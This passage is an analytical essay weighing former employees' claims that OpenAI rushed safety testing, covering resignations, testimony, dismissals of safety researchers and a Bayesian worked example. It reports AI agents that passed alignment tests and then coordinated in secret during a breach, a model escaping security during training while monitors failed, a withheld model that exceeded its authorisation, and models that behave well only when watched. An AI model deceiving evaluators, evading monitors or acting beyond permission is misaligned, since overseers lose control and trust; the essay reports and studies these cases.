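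The Times had seen the employees' emails, which were written before the breach and so could not have been shaped to fit it. Most of the testimony since 2024, by contrast, is recollection, sometimes given years later and after a falling-out. It is less clear whether the newspaper also saw the executives' answer in writing or learned of it from the employees.

If the account of the answer is right, executives wanted tests to fit a release date. Saunders described this pressure to the Senate, and anonymous staff described it before the GPT-4o launch. Such pressure makes it more likely that OpenAI shortened its tests, but doesn't show that it did. The employees had asked for better monitoring, not more testing time, so OpenAI could have refused and still run every test for as long as it had planned. The published part of the story doesn't name a model, though the timing suggests GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6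 Sol.

OpenAI did not deny that the exchange took place. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took every safety report seriously and had channels for raising concerns, according to a Chinese summary of the story (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). He also said OpenAI had recognised it needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its research. In the same story, employees said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. The lawsuits over GPT-4o had blamed Altman personally for rushing that launch, so it would be useful to know which executives answered the emails.

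### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, so he probably joined around spring 2023, about when GPT-4 came out. He led the safety team's transparency work and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). According to a Chinese retelling of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he also wrote that he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework.

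Robinson was better placed than any earlier named witness to see the whole release process. Leike and Saunders worked mainly on future systems, and Adler left in 2024. Someone who oversees a system card has to find out which tests the company ran, on which version of the model, and whether the results arrived before the launch. Robinson would very probably have known if staff had regularly run out of time.

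Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and was failing to reach "the level of care that I believe is needed" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He added that his former colleagues were smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices. His remark about sprinting is a first-hand description of the pace of launches, which would leave testers short of time unless the company kept adding staff or automating their work. But in the passages that the press quoted, he does not say that OpenAI shortened a particular test or overruled a tester who wanted more time.

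Robinson's main argument is against "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The objection would hold even if OpenAI completed every planned test before each launch, because it concerns what the company does about dangers that its tests do not find.

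Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power stations, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or stopping reactors from melting down. He also doubted that current tests could reveal a model's real intentions, since a model might behave well only because it was being watched. Running the same tests for more days would do little to solve this. He thought companies should develop the science to solve this problem before building much stronger systems.

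The most specific episode in the essay happened after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had tightened its security, but its defences failed again during a training run. A monitoring system raised the alarm but didn't shut the model down, and somebody stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI could check this account against its logs. Like the breach, the episode concerns the control of models inside the company, not how long they were tested before release.

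OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It said it would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage. The reply addressed the summer's incidents, which were easier to answer, but did not dispute Robinson's description of the pace of launches.

Some readers were suspicious of his motives. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), another Chinese account, quotes online comments that people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Wealth may explain why a person can afford to resign and speak, but it gives him little reason to invent a complaint, especially one that reflects badly on himself, as Robinson's does. He oversaw the reports in which OpenAI told the public it had tested its models adequately.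 If he led the drafting of the framework, he shared responsibility for a document that favours quick tests and sets no minimum time for any of them.

His view may have hardened quickly, since on 10 September he was still advertising on X for an editor to work on safety transparency. He may have been hiring for a team he planned to stay with, or making sure the work continued after he left.

### Evidence to the New York City Council

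Two days after the essay appeared, two former OpenAI researchers testified to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had helped organise the Right to Warn letter, testified under subpoena. Jacob Coxon, who had later worked at Anthropic and resigned in September, testified voluntarily. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports their testimony.

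Kokotajlo told the council that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" but "formed a swarm and coordinated in secret". He said OpenAI took days to find out. He sees the field as closer to psychology than to engineering because developers train their systems instead of designing them. As a result, he said, a company may think it has solved a problem when it has "just applied some duct tape that will fall off later".

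Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years before the breach, so on this subject he was an informed outsider. He appeared under subpoena, but he had been criticising the company publicly since 2024 and would probably have come anyway. In his example, the agents passed their alignment tests and misbehaved afterwards. If that is what happened, either the tests measured the wrong thing or the models behaved differently when the task changed, and doubling the time for testing might have produced the same reassuring scores. His evidence therefore supports the complaint that OpenAI's tests are inadequate, but slightly weakens the claim that a shortage of time is the cause.

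Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, and he blamed a "move fast, break things" attitude in the industry. He said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". He made this claim about several companies at once, shortly after leaving one of OpenAI's competitors. Gioino's account includes nothing from Coxon about how OpenAI tested a model before release.

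### The dismissals of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information. A week later Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang published a four-page letter denying misconduct. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's Mission Advisory Council. Each also posted an account on X. The table draws on Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and Koch.

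| Name | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by this person's account | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's inquiry into the breach | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | The breach investigation, and keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and never shared intellectual property |
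| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | She had old access from recruiting work, had asked for its removal, and reported the accident within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. Balesni called the dismissals a pretext and wrote that the three had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. All three denied going "outside the mandates of our jobs" in dealing with outsiders, and denied telling The Information, a technology news site, about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was difficult to monitor.

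OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a significant breach of trust and said the decision was unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. According to an NPR report carried by WNYC, the company said each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also released a memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

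These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The researchers may have believed that their contacts were part of the job, while OpenAI believed they had broken its rules for such contacts. A company can also enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. To choose between these explanations, outsiders would need to know what the three shared and how OpenAI treated others who did the same.

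OpenAI has not released the findings of its investigation, the policies it says the three researchers broke, or the dates and contents of any messages. The researchers have described their work but have not published what they sent to METR or anyone else. METR, which should have its own copies of some of the correspondence, declined to comment to NPR.

According to a later report, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Redwood had taken part in the inquiry into the breach, so contact with its staff was not suspicious in itself. The disappearing messages are harder to explain as official work, though many people who care about privacy use that setting for everything. If the messages are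 gone, neither side may be able to prove what they contained.

Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, also thought the company had disclosed too little. In 2024 he had argued against letting safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement. He now wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that it mattered a great deal what kind of information OpenAI was accusing them of mishandling.

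The letter says little about the narrower claim. It mainly concerns OpenAI's ability to monitor its most advanced models and its dealings with outside evaluators. Both affect how much testing can reveal, since evaluators learn more when they can read a model's reasoning. But the letter, as reported, does not allege that OpenAI gave anyone too little time before a launch. Korbak and Balesni had worked on an inquiry into an incident, which would not necessarily have shown them any release schedule.

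The dismissals may matter more for their effect on what other people say in future. The three warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Wang wrote that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". She has an obvious interest in saying so, but the dismissals can deter staff whether or not OpenAI treated her fairly. If staff do not know which outside contacts led to the dismissals, cautious employees will avoid all such contacts, including those the rules allow.

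The exit agreements that OpenAI withdrew in 2024 had discouraged departing employees from speaking out. The dismissals are more likely to discourage current employees, who know the current test schedules. Outside evaluators could also learn less, because they depend on staff to explain what they are looking at. The researchers feared that OpenAI would cut METR's access, but the company included METR in its November pilot of on-site assessment.

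### The House Democrats' letter

On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what they had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. In all, they asked 11 sets of questions and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer.

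The lawmakers also raised the two employees' emails about monitoring, and complained that OpenAI had not mentioned those warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. The omission suggests that Congress will learn about such warnings only if it asks directly or a journalist finds them, though it doesn't contradict anything OpenAI said. The lawmakers relied on the New York Times for their account of the emails, so their letter is not a second source for what the executives said.

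A full reply would show what the three had shared and settle much of the dispute about them, but it might not cover how long OpenAI tested its models. To learn that, Congress would need the emails, the executives' answers and the test calendar for the release they were discussing.

On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the Hugging Face incident with new monitors, and that they flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. The replay probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because finding a known failure in old records is easier than noticing a new one as it happens. But it also supports the two employees, who had asked for better monitoring months before the breach.

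### The Astra model that OpenAI withheld

The best evidence from this period against the former employees' testimony is OpenAI's decision, announced on 28 September, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's reason was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", as quoted in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). In other words, the model might do things nobody had permitted, which was what had gone wrong in July.

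OpenAI gave up the launch at about the worst time commercially, since its developer conference was the next day. It had kept to GPT-4o's launch date despite pleas for more time, but this time a test result stopped the release. This was a clear case of a safety procedure slowing OpenAI down, which Kokotajlo had complained in 2024 rarely seemed to happen.

One cancelled launch in September 2026 is weak evidence about earlier years. Congress and the press were watching OpenAI closely after the breach, and another agent acting without permission would have been far more damaging than a missed announcement. The testers also knew which fault to look for. The failed test shows that they had enough time to find this problem, but not whether they had enough time to find others.

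OpenAI had also released the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, apparently earlier in September. Koch points out that OpenAI's own published tests showed that the model was harder to monitor, and that the release came two days after the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". OpenAI may have judged that its other safeguards made up for this. Still, it accepted weaker monitoring only a few weeks before it was unwilling to accept a model that might exceed its instructions.

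Besides pausing a launch, OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models by early October. The House letter describes a pause in training, testing and tool use for the most capable models. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to keep the pause until independent oversight was in place. The pause shows that the company would accept delay after a serious incident, but not that any model got more time for testing, since OpenAI paused testing too.

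By 18 November the independent tester Artificial Analysis was ranking GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version than the one OpenAI withheld, among the strongest models available. If OpenAI corrected the fault and ran the same tests again, the cancelled launch led to the kind of delay former employees had been asking for, but the delay achieved much less if OpenAI relaxed the passing threshold instead. Comparing the two versions' results on staying within their authorisation, against the same threshold, would show which OpenAI did.

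## What the witnesses knew, why they spoke and who stayed silent

The witnesses had seen different parts of the company and made different allegations. In the table, "testing" means the allegation that OpenAI cut its safety tests short, and "review" means the allegation that a model was released, or nearly released, without a required approval. "Resources" means the allegation that safety research got too few resources, and "culture" means the allegation that OpenAI generally put products ahead of safety.

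| Witness | Role and time at OpenAI | Allegation | First-hand? | Oath and cross-examination | Stake | Independent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment; left May 2024 | Resources, culture | Yes, on resources | Neither | Shares at risk; soon joined Anthropic | About six people described the team's compute shortage |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, 2022 to April 2024 | Culture, review | Yes on culture, no on review | Neither in 2024 | Risked most of his family's wealth | Microsoft confirmed the India test |
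| William Saunders | Alignment researcher for three years, to February 2024 | Resources, culture, testing in general terms | Unclear on testing | Oath only | Has also worked at METR | None on testing |
| Helen Toner | Director, 2021 to November 2023 | Review, testing | No | Oath in the Senate and at the trial | Fell out with Altman | Same as for the India test and GPT-4o |
| Tasha McCauley | Director, November 2018 to November 2023 | Review | Partly | Oath; OpenAI could question her | Voted to dismiss Altman | Microsoft confirmed the India test |
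| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer; left autumn 2024 | Review (GPT-4 Turbo) | Yes, on what Altman told her | Oath; OpenAI could question her | Runs a competitor | None public |
| Rosie Campbell | AI policy, 2021 to late 2024 | Resources, culture | Yes | Both | Lost her team; joined a brief in Musk's lawsuit | OpenAI did close the team |
| Steven Adler | Led dangerous-capability tests; left November 2024 | Testing (thoroughness, not time) | No, used public documents | Neither | Writes a newsletter on AI safety | System cards |
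| David Robinson | Oversaw safety reports, about 2023 to 2026 | Culture | Yes | Neither | Criticised a process he had helped to run | Public launch dates |
| Anonymous sources on GPT-4o, 2024 | Mostly unreported | Testing | Probably some | Neither | Feared retaliation | OpenAI's representative confirmed the single week |
| Eight anonymous sources, 2025 | At least one was testing o3 | Testing | At least one | Neither | Unknown | METR's published dates |
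| Two employees who emailed executives, 2026 | Unreported | Culture (monitoring during tests) | Yes | Neither | Jobs at risk | The New York Times saw the emails |

### Who could have seen a test cut short

Of the seven former employees named in the table, four worked mainly on future systems or on policy. The other three worked more closely on releases. Adler had run tests, Robinson oversaw the reports on them, and Murati helped decide when a model was ready. None of these three has publicly described watching OpenAI cut a particular test short. The people who have described something like that are anonymous, so readers cannot check what jobs they held.

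The work the four did explains many of their complaints. According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell's team worried particularly about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies control most of the world's AI capability. In her farewell message to colleagues, she listed tests for dangerous capabilities among the policy questions she had worked on, but she could have done that work without knowing how many days the testers got.

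Researchers working on the control of future systems may also know more about current products than their job titles suggest. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, points out that they developed some of the best ways to stop today's models from writing malware or giving out bioweapon instructions. They could judge whether a safeguard was any good, but would still have had to learn about the schedule from someone else.

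Few OpenAI employees have been there long enough to have seen tests get shorter. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", as Bot Mutiny reports. Calvin French-Owen, who wrote an essay about the company after leaving in 2025, had been there for just over a year. In that time OpenAI grew from 1,000 people to 3,000, which put him in the top 30% by length of service, according to Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*. At least two-thirds of the staff had therefore arrived long after OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023. They could know that a test was shorter than planned, but they could not compare it with GPT-4's from their own experience.

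Most of OpenAI's earlier staff had left. Obsolete looked up 29 OpenAI authors listed on four papers from 2019 and 2020 and found only five still at the company in October 2024, though it may have counted some people more than once. Such turnover is common over five years in a young company, but it means that current employees' silence is weak evidence of whether tests used to be longer.

Robinson is the main exception among the named witnesses, since he was at OpenAI from about the time of GPT-4 and saw the reports on 12 launches. He wrote in his essay that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International, and he blamed culture instead of a missing rule. Bloomberg's story in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), describes him as having "previously" led the safety team's transparency work. He may have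 changed roles before he resigned, in which case he knew less about the last few launches than about the earlier ones.

Several people who probably knew a lot are missing from the table. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reports that Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced their departures in the same month as Murati. Obsolete reports that OpenAI had also moved Aleksander Madry out of a senior safety role that July. If any of them described how the company tested GPT-4o or o1, that account could be more useful than another general complaint, whichever side it supported.

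### Leavers, stayers and the accounts in between

People who dislike how a company works are more likely to leave it, and when they do, journalists are more likely to quote them than to quote a contented engineer who left for better pay. This selection effect makes OpenAI look worse than a survey of all its staff would.

Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of AGI and only about 16 remained. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said, though he could not speak for everyone who had left. OpenAI did not dispute the count in its statement to Goldman. If he was right, roughly half of the group had left within months, and the press was hearing mostly from that half. His count covers researchers on long-term risk, so it does not show how many of the people who tested releases had left, or why.

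Former employees do not all make the same complaint, either. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left in August 2024 after nearly four years, accused OpenAI of breaking copyright law in training its models. Jeffrey Wu, a lead author of the GPT-2 paper, told Vox that the company had reinterpreted its nonprofit mission to suit profit. Neither complaint is about testing. If former staff were just repeating accusations in the news, more of them would probably have complained about testing time.

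French-Owen's essay is the best-known favourable account. He wrote that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading the company's critics online, and that a large number of people were building safety systems. Most of them worked on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, bioweapons and attempts to trick a model with hidden instructions, while fewer worked on theoretical risks such as a model that seeks power. He also thought OpenAI should publish much more of this work.

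French-Owen had no obvious quarrel with OpenAI and was there when it released o1 and o3, so his account deserves some weight. It is evidence against the broadest complaint, that hardly anyone at OpenAI cares about safety. It is much weaker evidence against the claim about testing, because a company can employ many people on safety and still give them too few days before a launch. His praise is general and, like general criticism, doesn't show whether the o3 tests were rushed.

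French-Owen's account also fits the critics' better than it first seems to. Kokotajlo and Leike mostly complained that OpenAI neglected the dangers of future systems, and French-Owen agreed that those dangers were not the company's focus, though this bothered him less.

In an online discussion of the essay, someone who apparently worked at OpenAI at the time wrote that the company published most of its research on extreme risks and that "there just isn't that much" of it. They had never met resistance to publishing such work, but thought that the company valued shipping products far more than writing papers, and that most people would find it a much less pleasant place to do research on extreme risks. Another participant replied that they had met resistance on several projects at OpenAI. The first person accepted that their own experience was probably unusual and described themselves as far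 more willing than most to ignore rewards and promotion.

Joshua Achiam defended the company's leadership while he worked there. In November 2023 he wrote that Altman's record on safety was "far from perfect" but much better than the likely alternatives. He opened by disclosing that he had a financial interest in OpenAI, and said that in 2019 he had strongly opposed commercialising its work. His assessment predates the launches of 2024 and later. But it shows that someone inside OpenAI could have serious worries about commercial pressure and still decide to stay.

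Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, is harder to classify. After six years at OpenAI, he published a long explanation of his departure that did not openly attack the company, and he thanked Altman for comments on a draft. He called OpenAI "an exciting place for many kinds of work" and said he was glad to see it increase its investment in safety culture and processes. But he also wrote that AI companies do not give safety the attention it deserves by default. He listed "corner-cutting" both in preventing biased or invented answers and in investing to prevent catastrophic risks.

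Brundage made that charge against the industry as a whole. He may have meant that OpenAI was no worse than others, or he may have been polite. Obsolete suggests that someone who thinks OpenAI's culture can still improve might also hold back because harsh public criticism could scare away the safety-minded people who might improve it. Brundage's text gives this some support, since he urged people to work at OpenAI and told them that their actions would shape its culture. If this was his reason, he would have been mild in public even if he had serious doubts, so his mildness is weak evidence that he had none.

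He also had practical reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The company had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his later research. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so "may compromise the reality and/or perception of independence". Researchers who accept such help may find it harder to criticise the company, and outsiders will seldom hear about criticism they choose not to publish.

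Contracts, shares and career prospects kept other critics from speaking, and from October 2026 the dismissals of three safety researchers probably did too. Employees who stay can also face less obvious pressure. Kokotajlo told Goldman that majority opinion and employees' own incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside a company. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return in November 2023. At least one signatory later told Obsolete that they had changed their mind after learning more.

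Brundage thought people exaggerated the risk of speaking up, at least internally. Colleagues had told him they would miss his willingness to raise concerns, and he took this to mean they thought only some people could safely do so. In his farewell message he told them they had an "obligation" to speak up even when it was hard. His advice may have been sound for a senior adviser whom executives already listened to, but a new tester three days before a launch was in a weaker position.

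The two selection effects probably do not cancel out, because they affect different kinds of statement. Anyone who leaves unhappy can say that OpenAI puts products first, and since 2024 few contracts have stopped them. Someone who knows the dates of a test is likely to be bound by confidentiality and may still work there. So the public record probably has too many general complaints and too few specific accounts of testing, including accounts that would have cleared the company.

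### What each motive would lead a witness to say

A motive is easy to find for nearly every witness, but that does not by itself show that anything they said is false. It is more useful to ask whether the motive would lead someone to claim specifically that OpenAI cut its safety tests short.

OpenAI has pointed to critics who work for competitors. In April 2025, more than 30 people, including nine former employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block its restructuring. OpenAI's reply mentioned Anthropic as a place "where some of these former employees now work". The organisers said that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed worked there (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The point applies better to Leike, who went to Anthropic, and to Murati, who runs her own AI company.

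Anthropic benefits as a competitor if customers and job applicants think OpenAI is careless. But an Anthropic employee would have little reason to attack OpenAI over testing time, since METR did most of its work on one of Anthropic's models in a week. A broad remark about priorities would do the same damage without inviting that comparison. Leike's thread makes that broader criticism, so his new job at Anthropic is a fair reason to discount it a little. He ended the thread, though, by telling his former colleagues he believed they could "ship" the cultural change OpenAI needed (Fortune, 2024), which would be odd if his main aim was to help a competitor hire them.

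People who campaign for AI regulation have a more direct interest in the claim. Saunders asked the Senate to require outside tests, and Adler proposed a minimum testing period for every company. Both proposals look more urgent if voluntary testing is too short. In August 2024 Kokotajlo and Saunders also told the sponsor of a California AI safety bill in a letter that OpenAI's objections did "not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition was a betrayal of a 2022 plan, under which companies would test for dangers voluntarily and lawmakers would then model legislation on the results.

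These people may equally have campaigned because of what they saw at work. A tester who watched a company hurry would have good reason to want a law against it. Adler's interest in regulation matters least, because readers can check his criticism against the system cards.

In 2024 Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, three leading AI researchers, considered the fear that AI threatens humanity overhyped. If they were right and Kokotajlo's forecasts were far too gloomy, his belief in catastrophic risk would have led him to misjudge how much testing a model needs, but it would not change the fact that a test lasted nine days.

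Such a belief could still influence which stories a witness remembers and tells. Someone who expects disaster will notice a rushed launch and may forget three that went smoothly. This matters most for claims about frequency, such as Saunders' "repeatedly", because nobody has published a count.

Many of the witnesses had grievances. Leike lost arguments over computing power, Campbell lost her team, and Toner and McCauley left the board after trying to remove Altman. Brundage may have had one too. According to Meyer, OpenAI narrowed Brundage's job over the years from developing methods for testing the safety of AI and studying current regulation to working only on a possible superhuman AGI. His economics researchers had also just moved to a new chief economist. Meyer suggests that this may have finally prompted him to leave, though Brundage did not say so and did not reply to Fortune's questions.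 If Meyer is right, Brundage had more cause for resentment than most of the witnesses, though his account is the gentlest.

People with a grievance tend to complain about what happened to them. A research leader would complain about the compute budget, and a member of a dissolved team would complain about the dissolution. Only the testers would have a grievance about testing time. Someone who had worked 20-hour days to meet GPT-4o's launch date might well have been angry enough to exaggerate, and because these sources are anonymous, readers cannot judge how likely that is.

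Musk had the largest interest in the outcome of his lawsuit. Bloomberg Government reported that he wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and the removal of Altman and Brockman. The families suing over ChatGPT have an interest in the claim that testing was hurried, because it helps them show negligence. In both disputes the lawyers alleged more than the people they relied on had said, so a litigant's interest is a good reason to check the original statements.

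### How often whistleblowers turn out to be right

Nobody has measured how often former employees of AI companies are right about safety. Researchers have studied whistleblowers in other industries, where the allegations are mostly about fraud or misconduct at work.

NAVEX, which sells hotline systems, collects the results of reports that staff and others make to their own organisations. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations in 2025. The median organisation found 44% of allegations at least partly correct, excluding those with too little information to decide.

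Organisations upheld 69% of reports about product quality and safety, up from 46% in 2022, but only 16% of reports of retaliation. A complaint about rushed safety tests would probably count as a product safety report. However, many reports in that group may concern faults that an inspector can see, whereas people can disagree for years about whether a test was long enough.

Named reporters did better than anonymous ones, with median rates of 50% and 34%. This is only weak evidence against the anonymous sources on GPT-4o and o3, because newspapers normally know who their anonymous sources are and can check where they worked. An investigator may not know who filed an anonymous hotline report, and then cannot easily ask more questions.

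All these figures depend on employers judging complaints about themselves. An employer may dismiss a true complaint because it is embarrassing, which would make the real rate higher than the reported one. It may also readily uphold minor complaints because doing so does it little harm.

Kyle Welch, an accounting researcher at George Washington University, and Stephen Stubben of the University of Utah studied more than 2 million hotline reports from over 1,000 listed US companies between 2004 and 2017. Managers were 47.7% more likely to uphold a second-hand report than a first-hand one, Welch wrote in the business publication CFO. Compliance officers told him that people with second-hand knowledge usually check a story before reporting it, while some first-hand reports are frivolous or personal.

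Part of the gap may come from the subject matter. First-hand reports were more often about harassment and discrimination, and second-hand ones more often about accounting and business integrity. First-hand reports also contained more detail. The finding is a reason not to dismiss hearsay about OpenAI's tests, though it doesn't justify preferring hearsay to a tester's own account. Kokotajlo's report of the India test was second-hand, and Microsoft later confirmed that the test had taken place with GPT-4.

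Stubben and Welch, quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *Study* (2019), also argue that people with first-hand knowledge hold back because they fear retaliation or blame for their own part, and that they probably hold back more when the matter is serious. If this applies to OpenAI, the people who ran a badly rushed test would be among the least likely to describe it under their own names.

Allegations that reach a court seem to succeed less often. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) studied suits under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private people sue over frauds against the government and keep part of any money recovered. Only 30% of the suits settled, which raised the concern that rewards attract many baseless allegations. But a suit can fail for lack of proof even when the allegation is true, so the 30% figure doesn't show how many of the whistleblowers were honest. Whistleblowers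 had first complained inside the company in only half the cases, and they were less likely to do so at badly governed companies.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) started with frauds that had already come to light at large US companies. Employees had revealed 19% of them, more than auditors (14%) or the SEC (6%). Rewards for reporting frauds against the government led to more detection without more frivolous suits, a more favourable result than the settlement figure suggests. In the version published in 2010, they attributed the differences in who revealed frauds partly to access to information.

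That study shows that insiders often find what official monitors miss, but it looked only at real frauds, so it cannot show how many employees' accusations are false. Employees seemed to lose by speaking, except those who could claim a share of recovered money, according to a summary in Business Ethics (2010). OpenAI's critics could claim no such reward for saying that a test was too short.

The rates at which allegations held up range from 16% to 69%, and they measure different things. They give no reason to presume that the former employees are right or wrong, so even odds are a reasonable starting point.

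### A worked example with invented numbers

The likelihood ratio introduced earlier can be used to combine several accounts. The starting belief, expressed as odds, is multiplied by the ratio for each independent piece of evidence. Dividing the resulting odds by the odds plus one gives a probability. The numbers in this example are all invented to show the method and are not estimates about OpenAI.

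Suppose the odds that a company cut its tests short are 1 to 1, and a former employee then says that the company puts products before safety. If such a remark is twice as likely when the tests were cut short as when they were not, its likelihood ratio is 2. The odds become 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

Suppose someone produces a dated schedule showing that testers asked for four weeks and got one. It might be 16 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, the schedule would raise the claim's probability to 16/17, or 94%, even without the general complaint.

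Five general complaints seem to be even stronger evidence. Doubling even odds five times gives 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%. But this works only if the five people reached their views separately. If four of them are repeating what the first one told them, there is only one piece of evidence, and the probability should have stayed at 67%.

| Invented evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 50% |
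|---|---|---|
| One general complaint | 2 | 67% |
| Five complaints resting on one source | 2 | 67% |
| Five independent complaints, ignoring people who kept quiet | 32 | 97% |
| Five independent complaints, with 95 others free to speak who kept quiet | 4.5 | 82% |
| One documented incident | 16 | 94% |

The 82% comes from counting silence as evidence. Suppose 100 people have left the company, and each has a 4% chance of complaining if the tests were cut short and a 2% chance if they were not. Five complain. Together, their complaints are 32 times as likely if the tests were cut short. But each of the other 95 people is slightly less likely to have kept quiet in that case (96% rather than 98%), and including their silence reduces the ratio from 32 to about 4.5.

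That reduction is fair only if the 95 were free to speak. If a contract would have kept them quiet whatever they had seen, their silence isn't evidence either way, and the ratio goes back to 32. OpenAI's old exit agreements therefore make early silence hard to interpret.

A large company will nearly always have a critic among its former staff, so the existence of a complaint is very weak evidence that the tests were cut short. With 100 former employees, the chance of at least one complaint is about 98% if the tests were cut short and 87% if they were not. That ratio of 1.13 raises a 50% probability that they were cut short to only 53%.

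The accounts overlap, so it is unsafe to multiply their weight as if they were independent. Five of the nine former employees who signed the April 2025 letter had also joined the brief in Musk's lawsuit less than two weeks earlier. Two of those five, Hilton and Kokotajlo, had also signed the Right to Warn letter. Toner's remarks about GPT-4o drew on what others had said, and the families' lawyers quoted Leike and the Washington Post. Counting each letter, hearing and complaint as a new witness would count some people three times.

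A schedule for one launch could show that the company cut testing short that time, but it would be much weaker evidence about the next launch. A claim about the company's habits would need records from several releases, including some that nobody had complained about.
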